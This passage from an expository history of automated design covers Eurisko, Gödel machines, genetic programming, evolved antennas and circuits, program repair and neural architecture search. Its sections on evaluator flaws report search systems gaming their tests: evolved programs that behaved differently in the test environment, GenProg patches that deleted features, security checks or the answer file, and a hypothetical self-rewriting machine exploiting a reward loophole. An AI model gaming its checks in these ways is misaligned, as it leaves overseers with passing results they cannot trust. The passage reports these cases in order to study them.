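The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship so agile that nothing could hit it. Eurisko had found the design by accident, when the only survivor of a simulated battle was a lifeboat that the other side couldn't destroy. Lenat had never played the game before the tournament. In the final, he pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave this ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, then start the battle again, as often as he liked. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

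For 1982 the organisers changed the rules and prohibited repairs in battle. Eurisko produced a very different fleet, made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships, and won again. Some of what it had learned in 1981 still applied, including a heuristic that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to discontinue the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

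Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat readily admits that such tricks have little to do with real naval design, but he was trying to win a game, and in a game the rulebook is the evaluator. If a navy had used the same simulation to design real ships, these tricks would have exploited the evaluator just as much as H59 did.

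Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%. About once every 12 hours of computing, he went through the results, threw out heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He says that the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, and that neither he nor the program could have won alone. But in his other paper, he says that Eurisko found one of the tactics, building fighters that could reach the battle without a carrier, more or less by accident and didn't properly appreciate it.

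Nobody ran the same search with the same human help but only random changes, so it is unclear how much the heuristics contributed. Lenat argued that there were far too many possible fleets for random sampling to work. That may be true of blind guessing, but a simple hill climber can still succeed in a huge search space, as the 100-bit example shows. His own account of ships gradually gaining armour and losing agility suggests that small changes often helped here too. However, he also reports that in a simulation of evolving animals, random mutation got almost nowhere, while mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress. An online post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, proposes attempting the comparison on the game itself.

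### The dispute over AM and Eurisko

Other researchers had trouble working out what the programs did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, the first of these programs, as a case study of a wider fault in AI research: people built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They wrote that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure, which gave later researchers little to build on.

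Lenat and Brown answered in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a longer version of a conference paper from the year before. They argued that AM did well because its LISP representation suited mathematics. They also asked whether the meaning of AM's concepts resides in the program or in the person reading its output. In asking this they conceded quite a lot, since a reader who sees "prime numbers" in a few lines of code supplies most of the mathematics.

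In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase of MIT, who partly rebuilt both programs, explains how AM reached numbers. It replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers". This was AM's most impressive step, but AM used the heuristic behind it only once, and Haase shows that the heuristic could not have worked again on its own results.

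The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success as a demonstration but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. That seems a fair criticism of the field, though Haase points out that Lenat went back to explain his program's problems at a time when most AI researchers moved on.

Lenat never released Eurisko's code, and he later said he had not kept a copy. In November 2023, shortly after his death, a programmer found the files for AM, Eurisko and Traveller in an archive of old Stanford computer files (White_Flame, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*). Another programmer has since published a version that runs on a modern revival of the original LISP system (seveno4, *EURISKO*). This shows that the program existed and that it runs, which some people had doubted.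 Reproducing the tournament win would be much harder because, by Lenat's estimate, he was responsible for 60% of it.

### Evolving the procedures that do the evolving

In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a student at the Technical University of Munich, proposed a more uniform way to improve a search. His diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, starts from genetic programming. The procedures that mutate and recombine the candidate programs are themselves programs, so evolution could improve them too. A procedure's fitness would depend on the quality of the programs it produced. A third level could then evolve the procedures that alter the procedures, and so on without limit.

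Each extra level, however, multiplies the number of trials needed. On the 100-bit problem, judging a mutation procedure takes at least one run of the one-parent algorithm, or about 1,000 trials. Comparing 1,000 procedures takes about a million trials. If each candidate on the third level needs a search of that size, comparing 1,000 of them takes a billion. Lenat had noticed the same problem on a smaller scale in Eurisko, which took about ten times as much effort to test a heuristic as to test an ordinary concept. Any fault in the evaluator at the bottom also affects the upper levels, because all their scores derive from it.

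Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) avoids testing altogether. A Gödel machine has one part that works on its task and another that searches for mathematical proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, its environment and the rewards it is supposed to collect. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that

$$E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;\text{rewrite now}\right] > E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;\text{do not rewrite now}\right]$$

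Here r(τ) is the reward at time τ, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is again the expected value. The right-hand side includes everything the machine might gain by keeping its current program and continuing to look for a better rewrite. If the axioms are true, a proven rewrite is therefore better than waiting for another one, and the machine could never accept a rewrite with the kind of bug that spoiled Eurisko's control code.

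In practice, the Gödel machine's demand for proof would also block almost all useful changes. Theorists can prove that one mutation rule is better than another at maximising the number of ones in a string of bits, because one line of mathematics defines the whole problem. To prove that a new learning rate will help a neural network recognise photographs, the machine would need axioms about the photographs the network will see, and nobody can write those down. Researchers test the new rate instead, but the Gödel machine cannot accept a good test result as proof.

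Finding a proof is also a search, with very little to guide it. Schmidhuber's machine runs programs that print proofs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If each extra bit halves the share, a 100-bit program gets about one part in 2¹⁰⁰, which is as bad as blind guessing on the bit-string problem. Another limit would remain however much computing the machine had. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine might have to reject some real improvements because it could not prove that they were improvements.

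If a working Gödel machine's definition of reward had a loophole like the one H59 found, the machine could correctly prove that exploiting it would increase its reward, and then rewrite itself to do so. The design has remained theoretical. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps the name but replaces the proofs with tests.

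## 1985–2015: evolved circuits, antennas and software

Friedberg had tried to evolve programs by changing single instructions in 64 fixed places, but his method did worse than chance. In the 1980s several researchers tried again, representing programs in a form that was easier to take apart and recombine. Their method became known as genetic programming.

### Programs as trees

Nichael Cramer published an early version of genetic programming in 1985. In his first language, a program was a list of statements that called one another. Langdon notes in his bibliography of the field that this caused problems with crossover. If statement 3 calls statement 5, and crossover replaces statement 5, then the meaning of statement 3 also changes. Cramer's second language nested the called statement inside the calling one, so each program had the shape of a tree, and his crossover swapped whole branches.

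Cramer used the trees to evolve short programs that multiply two numbers. These programs appeared 72% more often than in a control sample, a real but modest gain. He had to cut off programs that ran too long, use the fitness score to limit program size, and base part of that score on what happened inside a program, not just on its answer.

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford who had studied under Holland, made the method widely known with a 1992 book. According to a 2006 profile in Popular Science, he had the idea on a flight home from a conference in 1987, after a career selling instant-win lottery tickets to American states.

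The target from Koza and Poli's tutorial, x² + x + 1, is small enough to show how crossover works on trees. Suppose the population contains x² + 3 and 2(x + 1):

```
  Parent A         Parent B          Child

     +                ×                +
    / \              / \             /   \
   ×   3            2   +           ×     +
  / \                  / \         / \   / \
 x   x                x   1       x   x x   1
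```

The computer picks a random point in each parent, here the 3 in parent A and the lower + in parent B. It copies parent A and replaces the 3 with a copy of parent B's branch x + 1. The child is x·x + (x + 1), which is the target. If fitness is the total error at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, parent A has an error of 6, parent B has an error of 4 and the child has none.

That pair of points was lucky. Each parent has five nodes, so there are 25 ways to move a branch of B into A, and only this one reaches the target. Of the other 24 children, six tie with the better parent, seven tie with the worse one, and eleven are worse than both.

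*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the usual refinements. Most nodes in a tree are leaves, so choosing crossover points uniformly would mostly swap one leaf for another. Koza therefore chose a function 90% of the time and a leaf 10%. Subtree mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one, and point mutation replaces one symbol with another that takes the same number of inputs. To choose a parent, the computer usually draws a few programs at random and takes the best. Because this ignores how much better the winner is, a single outstanding program can't immediately fill the next generation with its children.

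Any branch may end up anywhere in a tree, so every function must accept any value. Division, for instance, needs a rule for dividing by zero. Such rules prevent arithmetic trees from crashing, which was one of the problems with random machine instructions. The lecture slides *evolving future math* list settings for a small run of this kind: 1,000 programs, at most 51 generations, and no tree more than 17 levels deep after crossover.

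### Seventy-six results

By 2010 Koza thought the method had proved itself. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, listed at least 76 results that he considered competitive with human work. To qualify, a result had to meet at least one of eight criteria:

- It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would itself qualify for a patent.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new.
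- It equals or beats an entry in an archive of results kept by an international panel of experts.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it came about.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
- It equals or beats something that its field regarded as an achievement when it was first discovered.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
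- It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

Some of the criteria are much harder to meet than others. Koza's list includes quantum algorithms better than any published before, but also a team of simulated football players that finished mid-table among 34 human-written teams. Repeating an achievement from 1917 counts as much as making a new one. The list also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

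Patents are the most objective part of the evidence. In 31 cases, genetic programming produced a design that did what a patented invention does, infringed a patent or was newly patentable. One of the existing patents dates from the nineteenth century, 21 from the twentieth and seven from the twenty-first. The other two cases were new inventions. Koza examined six recent circuits and six lens systems and found that only one evolved design in each group infringed the original patent. The others did the same job differently, so the researchers probably had not simply built the answer into the search.

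One of those lenses was a wide-angle eyepiece. Popular Science reports that the run started with 75,000 random lens designs and took 295 generations, so it tested about 22 million candidates. The winning design's field of view was 10 degrees wider than the patented eyepiece's 55 degrees.

Koza also argued that the results became more impressive as computers became faster. His own group had produced 28 of them by 2002, on five successive systems:

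| System | Years in use | Speed relative to the first | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II machines | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The LISP machine solved toy problems, the Parsytec reproduced twentieth-century inventions, and the Pentiums reproduced six twenty-first-century ones. The two new inventions came from a 28.8-day run on the Pentiums, where a typical run took 3.4 days.

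This is suggestive, but the group also gained experience over those 15 years and deliberately moved on to harder targets. The results in the table also don't rise steadily with computing speed, since the Alpha system was seven times as fast as the Parsytec and produced only two. Koza credits Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, but by his figures faster processors contributed only a factor of 14 to the 13,900-fold gain. The remaining factor of 1,000 came from using 1,000 machines instead of one. He also didn't report how a simple hill climber would have done with the same computing time.

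### A filter grown from one wire

Koza's best-known circuit is a low-pass filter. His group specified that it should pass signals with frequencies below 1,000 hertz and block those above 2,000.

Each candidate was a program for building a circuit. It started from an embryo, usually a single wire between input and output, and its instructions turned wires into components or split them into parallel or series branches. A standard circuit simulator then calculated the resulting circuit's output at about a hundred frequencies, and the fitness was the total deviation from the output the group had specified.

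The best circuit in the first random generation had one working part, a capacitor connecting the signal path to ground. A capacitor passes high frequencies more easily than low ones, so the circuit filtered the signal, but very poorly. The final circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor to ground and an inductor (a coil that impedes high frequencies) in the signal path. Koza later learned that it infringed a patent George Campbell obtained in 1917.

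Evolution could find this design because one rung filters a little and two rungs filter more, so each addition can improve a candidate's score. Koza noticed the same pattern in other successful runs. The best candidate in the first generation nearly always had only one or a few working parts, because a random design with many parts would work only if they were all connected correctly and had matching values. For example, the run that rediscovered a 1940 eyepiece began with a single lens that roughly focused the light and ended with four lenses.

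He also argued that his group and others had supplied little expertise. They mostly adopted notation that engineers in each field already used, such as the table of surfaces and glass types that describes a lens. Representing the designs did take little expertise, but the simulators that evaluated them contained decades of electrical and optical knowledge, and running them took up most of the computing time.

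The two patentable inventions concerned controllers, such as the device that holds an oven at a set temperature. The most common type, the PID controller, reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers must decide how strongly it reacts to each, and many use rules that Ziegler and Nichols published in 1942. Koza's group evolved better rules, as well as other types of controller that outperformed a PID controller set by the standard rules. The US patent, issued in January 2005, covered both. It names Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter as the inventors, although Popular Science described it as one of the first granted to a nonhuman designer.

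People still had to recognise inventions. In 2001, Koza told MIT Technology Review, for *Origin of the Patents*, that his programs had probably produced something nobody had thought of, "but we don't know it". An expert would have had to go through tens of thousands of surviving designs to find out. Comparing results with existing patents was easier, but it could only identify things someone had already invented.

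### The antenna on Space Technology 5

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission put three small satellites into orbit in March 2006. Each needed an antenna that would transmit at about 8.5 gigahertz and receive at about 7.2, fit inside a cylinder 15 centimetres in height and diameter, and weigh no more than 165 grams. It also had to give an adequate signal in every direction around the satellite, at angles of 40 to 80 degrees from its axis. A wide beam and a wide range of frequencies are difficult to combine. The mission's contractor had designed a helical antenna with four coiled wires.

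At NASA's Ames Research Center, Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden used evolution to design antennas. In one version, each candidate was a program that drew an antenna arm in three dimensions, using instructions to add a given length of wire or turn by a given angle. The software made four copies of the arm, spaced evenly around the axis, and simulated the performance of the whole antenna. It repeated the simulation with small random errors in the shape and scored the design by its worst result. This penalized designs that worked only if every bend was perfect, which no workshop could achieve.

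After several hundred generations, the winning design "looked like a bent paper clip", Lohn told Popular Science. He had no background in antenna design and at first thought it was a mistake, but a prototype met the requirements in a test chamber.

Lohn's group reported an efficiency of 93% for a pair of evolved antennas, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's. The group put the work at about three person-months, compared with five for the contractor's design. Then NASA changed the orbit, and the antenna also had to cover directions close to the axis, which the first evolved design could not do. The group rewrote the fitness score, ran the search again and had new hardware in about a month. This may be the best argument for the method here, because a person who has spent months adjusting a helix can't restart so easily. The efficiency figures compare one evolved design with one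 human design, so they don't show that evolution was better than other computer search methods.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Koza and the NASA group scored their candidates in simulation, but Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, scored his on a real chip. He described the result in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on a string of bits that the user loads. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure, and ran a genetic algorithm on a population of 50 strings.

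The circuit had to distinguish a 1,000-hertz tone from a 10,000-hertz tone by keeping its output high for one and low for the other. Engineers would normally use a clock or timing components for this, but Thompson provided neither. The cells react within billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to measure times far longer than its own reactions. For each candidate, a computer loaded the string into the chip, played the tones and measured the average output voltage. After two to three weeks and several thousand generations, the chip separated the tones perfectly.

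Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He set cells to a constant value one at a time and found that most of the 100 were unnecessary. But a few affected the result even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They may have acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts. When he loaded the same bits into a different area of the chip, the circuit worked less well. It also went wrong outside the temperature range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved.

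Chip designers avoid such effects because they vary from chip to chip. The genetic algorithm's score did not penalize them, since it measured only whether this part of this chip could separate two tones in this laboratory. The result was both ingenious and badly overfitted. Thompson later scored candidates on several chips held at different temperatures, which produced circuits that tolerated the differences. The NASA group used random errors in the wire for the same purpose.

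### Flaws in the test

Thompson's circuit did what he had asked, but in a way he hadn't foreseen. In other cases, a candidate gets a high score without doing the job. Researchers had long told each other such stories, and Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of others collected first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them by how fast they moved. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but some runs produced tall, rigid towers that gained speed during the short test by falling over. Sims had to stop creatures from benefiting from their initial height.

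Charles Ofria was evolving small programs that copy themselves, and for one experiment he wanted to remove every mutation that made copying faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if its copying rate had gone up. Copying rates in the main population rose anyway. The test inputs differed from those in the main environment, and programs had evolved that copied themselves only when they received the main environment's inputs. After Ofria made the inputs alike, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test by chance.

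People contribute stories like these because they are memorable, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. But it does show that problems like Lenat's H59 were not unique to Eurisko. Exploiting a flaw requires no intent to cheat, because a search with enough trials will come across a flaw if the variation operator can reach one.

### Searching for faster machine code

A flaw of this kind matters less when correctness is easy to define and possible to prove. This is roughly true of superoptimisation, the search for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that does a given job. Henry Massalin introduced the term in *Superoptimizer* (1987). Massalin's program used exhaustive search rather than evolution. It tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, and ran each on a few test inputs to eliminate the wrong ones quickly.

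One of its results computes the sign of a number: 1 if it is positive, 0 if it is zero and −1 if it is negative. A programmer would normally use comparisons and jumps, but the superoptimiser found a version with four arithmetic instructions and no jumps. The first doubles the number, which moves its sign bit into the processor's carry flag. The second subtracts a second register and the carry from that same register, leaving −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise. The third negates the doubled number, which sets the carry unless the original number was zero. The fourth adds the second register to itself plus the carry, which gives −1, 0 or 1.

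Exhaustive search reaches its limit very soon. If there are 100 possible instructions for each place, there are 100 million sequences of four and 10²⁴ sequences of twelve. In *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013), Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken at Stanford replaced it with a random walk. Their program, STOKE, keeps one candidate and changes it by replacing an instruction, altering part of one or swapping two. The cost c of a candidate combines the number of wrong output bits on the test inputs with an estimate of the running time. STOKE accepts a change that leads to a new cost c′ with probability

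$$P = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\beta (c' - c)}\right)$$

STOKE works much like simulated annealing. If β is 0.1, it accepts 37% of proposed changes that add 10 to the cost and less than 1% of those that add 50.

Counting wrong bits makes the walk possible because code that gets 60 of 64 output bits right scores better than code that gets 30 right. Once a candidate passes all the tests, STOKE tries to prove that the candidate matches the original code on every input. If the proof attempt finds an input on which the two differ, STOKE adds that input to the tests and continues searching. For one routine from a widely used encryption library, STOKE found code that was 16 instructions shorter than the output of a leading compiler at its highest ordinary setting and ran 1.6 times as fast.

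This evaluator is as strict as any in the field, but it works only on small pieces of code. STOKE handled loop-free sequences of some tens of instructions, and proofs about whole applications were not feasible.

### GenProg and program repair

GenProg took on whole applications by changing very little of them. Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest presented it in 2009 as a way of repairing bugs automatically, and it is on Koza's list of 76. It needs the program's source code, some tests that the program already passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. It then works as follows:

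1. Run the tests and record which statements each one executes. Statements that only the failing tests reach are the main suspects, and statements that passing tests reach as well get a much lower weight.
2. Create a set of candidate patches. Each patch is a list of edits at suspect statements. An edit deletes a statement, replaces it with another, or inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program.
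3. Apply each patch, compile the program and run the tests. The fitness is a weighted count of the tests passed, with more weight on those that used to fail. A program that does not compile gets zero.
4. Select the better patches, combine their lists of edits by crossover and add further random edits.
5. Stop when a patch passes every test, then remove any edits that turn out to be unnecessary.

GenProg copies every statement it adds from elsewhere in the program, on the assumption that missing code, such as a check for an empty value, probably already exists there.

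One of GenProg's early repairs concerned Microsoft's Zune music players, many of which froze on 31 December 2008. Their clock software turned a count of days into a year by subtracting the length of one year after another. In a leap year, it subtracted 366 days only if more than 366 were left. On the last day of a leap year exactly 366 were left, so it subtracted nothing and looped forever. GenProg deleted the subtraction from inside that condition and inserted a copy just after it. The loop then ended and gave the right year.

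In 2012, Le Goues, Michael Dewey-Vogt, Forrest and Weimer reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs in a much larger trial. The bugs came from eight open-source programs, including PHP, Python and Wireshark, with about five million lines of code in total. The group rented cloud computers and gave each bug ten runs of up to 12 hours, each with at most ten generations of 40 patches. The whole experiment, including failed attempts, cost about $400, or a little over $7 per reported repair.

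In 2014 Yuhua Qi and colleagues cast doubt on the value of GenProg's evolutionary search with a simple baseline, RSRepair, which makes the same kinds of edit but chooses them at random, without using earlier scores. RSRepair needed fewer trials than GenProg on 23 of the 24 bugs they compared. Most of the repairs consisted of one or two edits, so crossover had little to combine.

In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard at MIT examined GenProg's reported patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*. For most of the 55 bugs, the patched program did not produce the right output on the tests. These patches had been accepted partly because some test scripts checked only whether the program exited normally, not what it printed. GenProg had patches that produced the right output on the tests for 18 bugs, and the MIT group judged them correct for only two.

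Most of the other patches had the same effect as deleting part of the program. If a feature crashes, removing it stops the crash, and the program then passes every test unless another test uses that feature. Some patches removed security checks. To demonstrate the problem, the group wrote Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg, and at least as many that passed the tests.

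This was evaluator exploitation on a large scale, in a system whose developers knew about the problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes two examples from GenProg. In one, the test checked only that a sorting program's output was in order, and the repaired program returned an empty list. In the other, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and the winning candidate deleted the file.

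Automatic repair could still be useful if a person reviewed each patch that passed the tests before installing it. The companies that later used such tools mostly worked this way. Facebook's SapFix, which its engineers described in 2019, proposed fixes for crashes in six production systems, each with tens of millions of lines of code. It used mutation and templates from past human fixes, could suggest undoing the change that had caused a crash, and left the final decision to an engineer. A smaller system, at a rehabilitation centre in Iceland, searched each night for repairs to errors that staff had run into during the day. Saemundur Haraldsson and colleagues reported in 2017 that it had fixed 22 bugs in six months.

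### Why evolved programs stayed small

GenProg worked on programs of up to millions of lines, but it usually produced only a line or two of code. Genetic programming that started from scratch produced formulas, short routines and circuits with dozens of components. Nobody evolved a web browser or an operating system, apparently for several reasons.

Random edits rarely improve a program, and many break it. *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness* describes how Java's syntax makes crossover and mutation hard to implement, and proposes evolving bytecode instead, the simpler instructions into which Java programs are translated. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Eric Schulte and colleagues found that more than 30% of random changes to ordinary software left all the test results unchanged. Together, these findings resemble Minsky's "mesas", in which a small change usually has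 either no effect on performance or a large one.

Correct syntax also leaves unsolved Minsky's other difficulty, that instructions depend on each other. A routine that computes factorials by calling itself needs a condition that stops it and a line that multiplies n by the factorial of n − 1. It never finishes if the condition is missing, and if the multiplication is missing it always returns 1, which is right only for 0 and 1. Each half is nearly worthless alone, so selection does little to preserve it until the other half appears. Each rung of Koza's filter, by contrast, was useful by itself.

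Evolved programs also tend to accumulate code that does nothing, which researchers call bloat. Suppose a tree has 100 nodes, 90 of which are in a branch that the program multiplies by zero. If crossover picks a node at random, nine times out of ten it changes something inside the useless branch, and the child is exactly as good as its parent. A lean program with the same output is far more likely to have damaged children. Bloated programs therefore leave more good offspring, and the programs in the population get larger without getting better. The limit of 17 levels in the settings above restrains this growth, as did Cramer's use of fitness to limit size in 1985. But such limits don't make the remaining edits more useful, and a strict one can exclude programs that need to be large.

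Finally, test suites give coarse scores. The filter's score added up small deviations at a hundred frequencies, and STOKE's counted individual bits. For a typical bug, GenProg had only one or a few failing tests, and an almost correct patch usually failed them just as a useless one did. Its score showed whether a patch had broken something else but seldom whether it was close to a fix, which may be why random search did so well against it. Tests of large programs are also slow. GenProg's settings allowed about 4,000 candidates per bug, whereas the eyepiece run had tested 22 million.

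In 2010 Koza expected faster computers to produce a growing number of increasingly complex results. He calculated that an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes a decade later, making it 100 times faster. That helps a great deal when each new part improves the result on its own. But when several parts must be right at once, and each extra part multiplies the number of trials by 100, a decade of faster computers allows only one more part. Large programs needed a source of edits that were less often destructive, which language models eventually provided.

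## 1989–2020: automated design of neural networks

Random edits break most computer programs, but a small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its output and error only slightly. This makes weights a natural target for evolutionary search, and several groups tried evolving them in the late 1980s.

Montana and Davis (1989), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, evolved the 126 weights of a network that judged whether a line in an underwater sonar recording was of an interesting type. They used 236 training examples and a population of usually 50 candidates, each a list of all the weights. The most effective mutation changed all the weights leading into two randomly chosen units, instead of picking weights from all over the network. Montana and Davis thought that the weights entering a unit work as a group, much as Minsky had said of the instructions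 in a subroutine.

They compared the genetic algorithm with gradient descent using backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributes to the error. With roughly equal computing time, the genetic algorithm reached a lower error.

This result did not hold up well. In *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training*, Kitano (1990) complained that nobody could replicate it, because the sonar data were inaccessible and the original paper said too little about its version of backpropagation. He compared a genetic algorithm with quickprop, a faster variant of backpropagation, on networks that had to copy a pattern from input to output. To reduce the error to a tenth of its maximum, the genetic algorithm needed about 8 times as much computation as quickprop on the smallest network and 135 to 240 times as much on the five larger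 ones.

Rechenberg's formula suggests why. For a network with a million weights, the search would need about 3.4 million complete tests each time it halved its distance from the best point, whereas gradient descent needs only one calculation per step.

There is no gradient for adding a unit or a connection to a neural network. Harp, Samad and Guha were already using a genetic algorithm in 1989 to choose a network's structure and learning parameters, and this use of evolution proved more lasting than using it to train weights.

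### NEAT

Mixing two networks of different structure is harder than mixing two strings of bits. Suppose one network has hidden units (units between the inputs and outputs) in the order A, B, C, and another has the same units in the order C, B, A. Both compute the same function. If a child takes its first unit from the second network and the rest from the first, it gets C, B, C and loses A. Ten hidden units have over 3.6 million equivalent orders.

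In 2002, Stanley and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* proposed a remedy called NEAT. It writes a network as a list of connections and numbers each new connection in sequence across the whole run. Descendants inherit these numbers unchanged. Two connections with the same number therefore have the same origin and the same place in the network, even if their weights differ.

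For example, suppose one parent has connections 1 to 5 and 8, and the other has 1 to 7, 9 and 10. Connections 1 to 5 match, so the child takes each of them from either parent at random. It takes the unmatched ones from the fitter parent.

The numbers also show how closely two networks are related. NEAT calculates a distance

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \bar W$$

where E counts the unmatched connections beyond the end of the other parent's list, D counts the other unmatched ones, and W̄ is the average difference between the weights of matching connections. N is the number of connections in the larger network, but it can be set to 1 for networks with fewer than 20. In the example, E is 2 (connections 9 and 10) and D is 3 (6, 7 and 8). With Stanley and Miikkulainen's usual settings of 1, 1 and 0.4 for the three coefficients, the distance is at least 5. Their threshold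 for separate species was 3, so these two networks would rarely mate at all.

NEAT uses species to protect new structure. A new unit often makes a network worse until evolution has tuned its weights, and the network would die out before then if it had to compete with the whole population. NEAT therefore divides each network's fitness by the size of its species, so a species gets offspring in proportion to its average fitness, whatever its size. A new species of 5 networks with an average fitness of 80 gets 80% as many offspring as an established species of 50 with an average of 100.

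NEAT also adds units without changing a network's behavior much. It splits an existing connection, then gives the first half a weight of 1 and the second half the old weight. Every run begins with networks that have no hidden units, so the search starts with as few weights as possible.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart with two hinged poles, which a network had to keep upright by pushing the cart. When the network received the speeds of the cart and poles as inputs, NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average. ESP, the best earlier method, which kept the network's structure fixed, needed 3,800, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the speeds, NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations and ESP needed 169,466, mostly because ESP got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution.

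In the version without speeds, the score penalised oscillation, because an earlier group had found that a network could keep the poles up by jerking the cart back and forth without estimating the speeds.

Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT one at a time, using the easier version of the task:

| Version | Evaluations in successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0 |
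| No crossover | 5,557 | 0 |
| Random structures at the start | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species, random structures at the start | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed structure | 30,239 | 80% |

These tests were unusually careful for their time, and they show that the parts depend on each other. They don't show that a fixed structure is a handicap in itself, since ESP solved the same task with a fixed structure in 3,800 evaluations. NEAT's solutions on this task had at most four hidden units, but networks that recognise photographs need millions of weights. Later researchers therefore mostly used evolution to choose the structure and gradient descent to train the weights.

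### Nine trials on a grid

One can automate the choice of hyperparameters for a given architecture before trying to automate the choice of the architecture itself. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) claimed that several recent records in image classification had come from better settings of existing techniques rather than new ideas.

The usual automatic method was grid search, which takes a few values of each setting and tries every combination. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that grid search wastes trials when only some of the settings matter, and that drawing all the settings at random does better.

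Suppose a network has two settings to tune, the learning rate and one that turns out to have almost no effect. A grid of nine trials tests just three learning rates, say 0.01, 0.1 and 1, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different ones. Suppose also that the good learning rates occupy a tenth of the range from 0.001 to 10, measured on a logarithmic scale. The random trials then have a 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% chance of testing at least one of them, compared with about one in three for the grid.

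Someone who knew which setting mattered could use all nine trials to tune it and do even better. But Bergstra and Bengio found that the important settings differed between data sets. They trained small networks with seven hyperparameters on eight image tasks. The learning rate always mattered, the others mattered only on some tasks, and between one and four hyperparameters had much influence on any one task. Eight random trials matched or beat grids averaging 100 trials.

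If 5% of all combinations of settings are good enough, 59 random trials have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95% chance of including at least one of them, regardless of the number of settings. A combination in the best 5% may still be far from the best possible. On a harder problem with 32 settings, where experts had combined a grid with their own judgement, random search matched their results on four data sets, beat them on one and did worse on the other two.

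Bergstra and Bengio recommended random search as the baseline for any cleverer method. This advice became important when the methods grew very expensive.

### A network that designs networks

Most architecture searches in the next few years used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. A typical search trained candidate networks on 45,000 of the photographs and scored them on another 5,000, the validation set. It kept the remaining 10,000, the test set, for the final result. The candidates were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge.

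At Google, Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, described an architecture as a sequence of choices and trained another neural network, the controller, to make those choices well. For each layer, the controller picked a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. This gives 64 combinations per layer, or about 10²⁷ for 15 layers. The controller also chose each layer's skip connections, which are direct inputs from earlier layers.

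The computer built each network, trained it and used its validation accuracy as the reward. It then changed the controller's parameters θ in the direction

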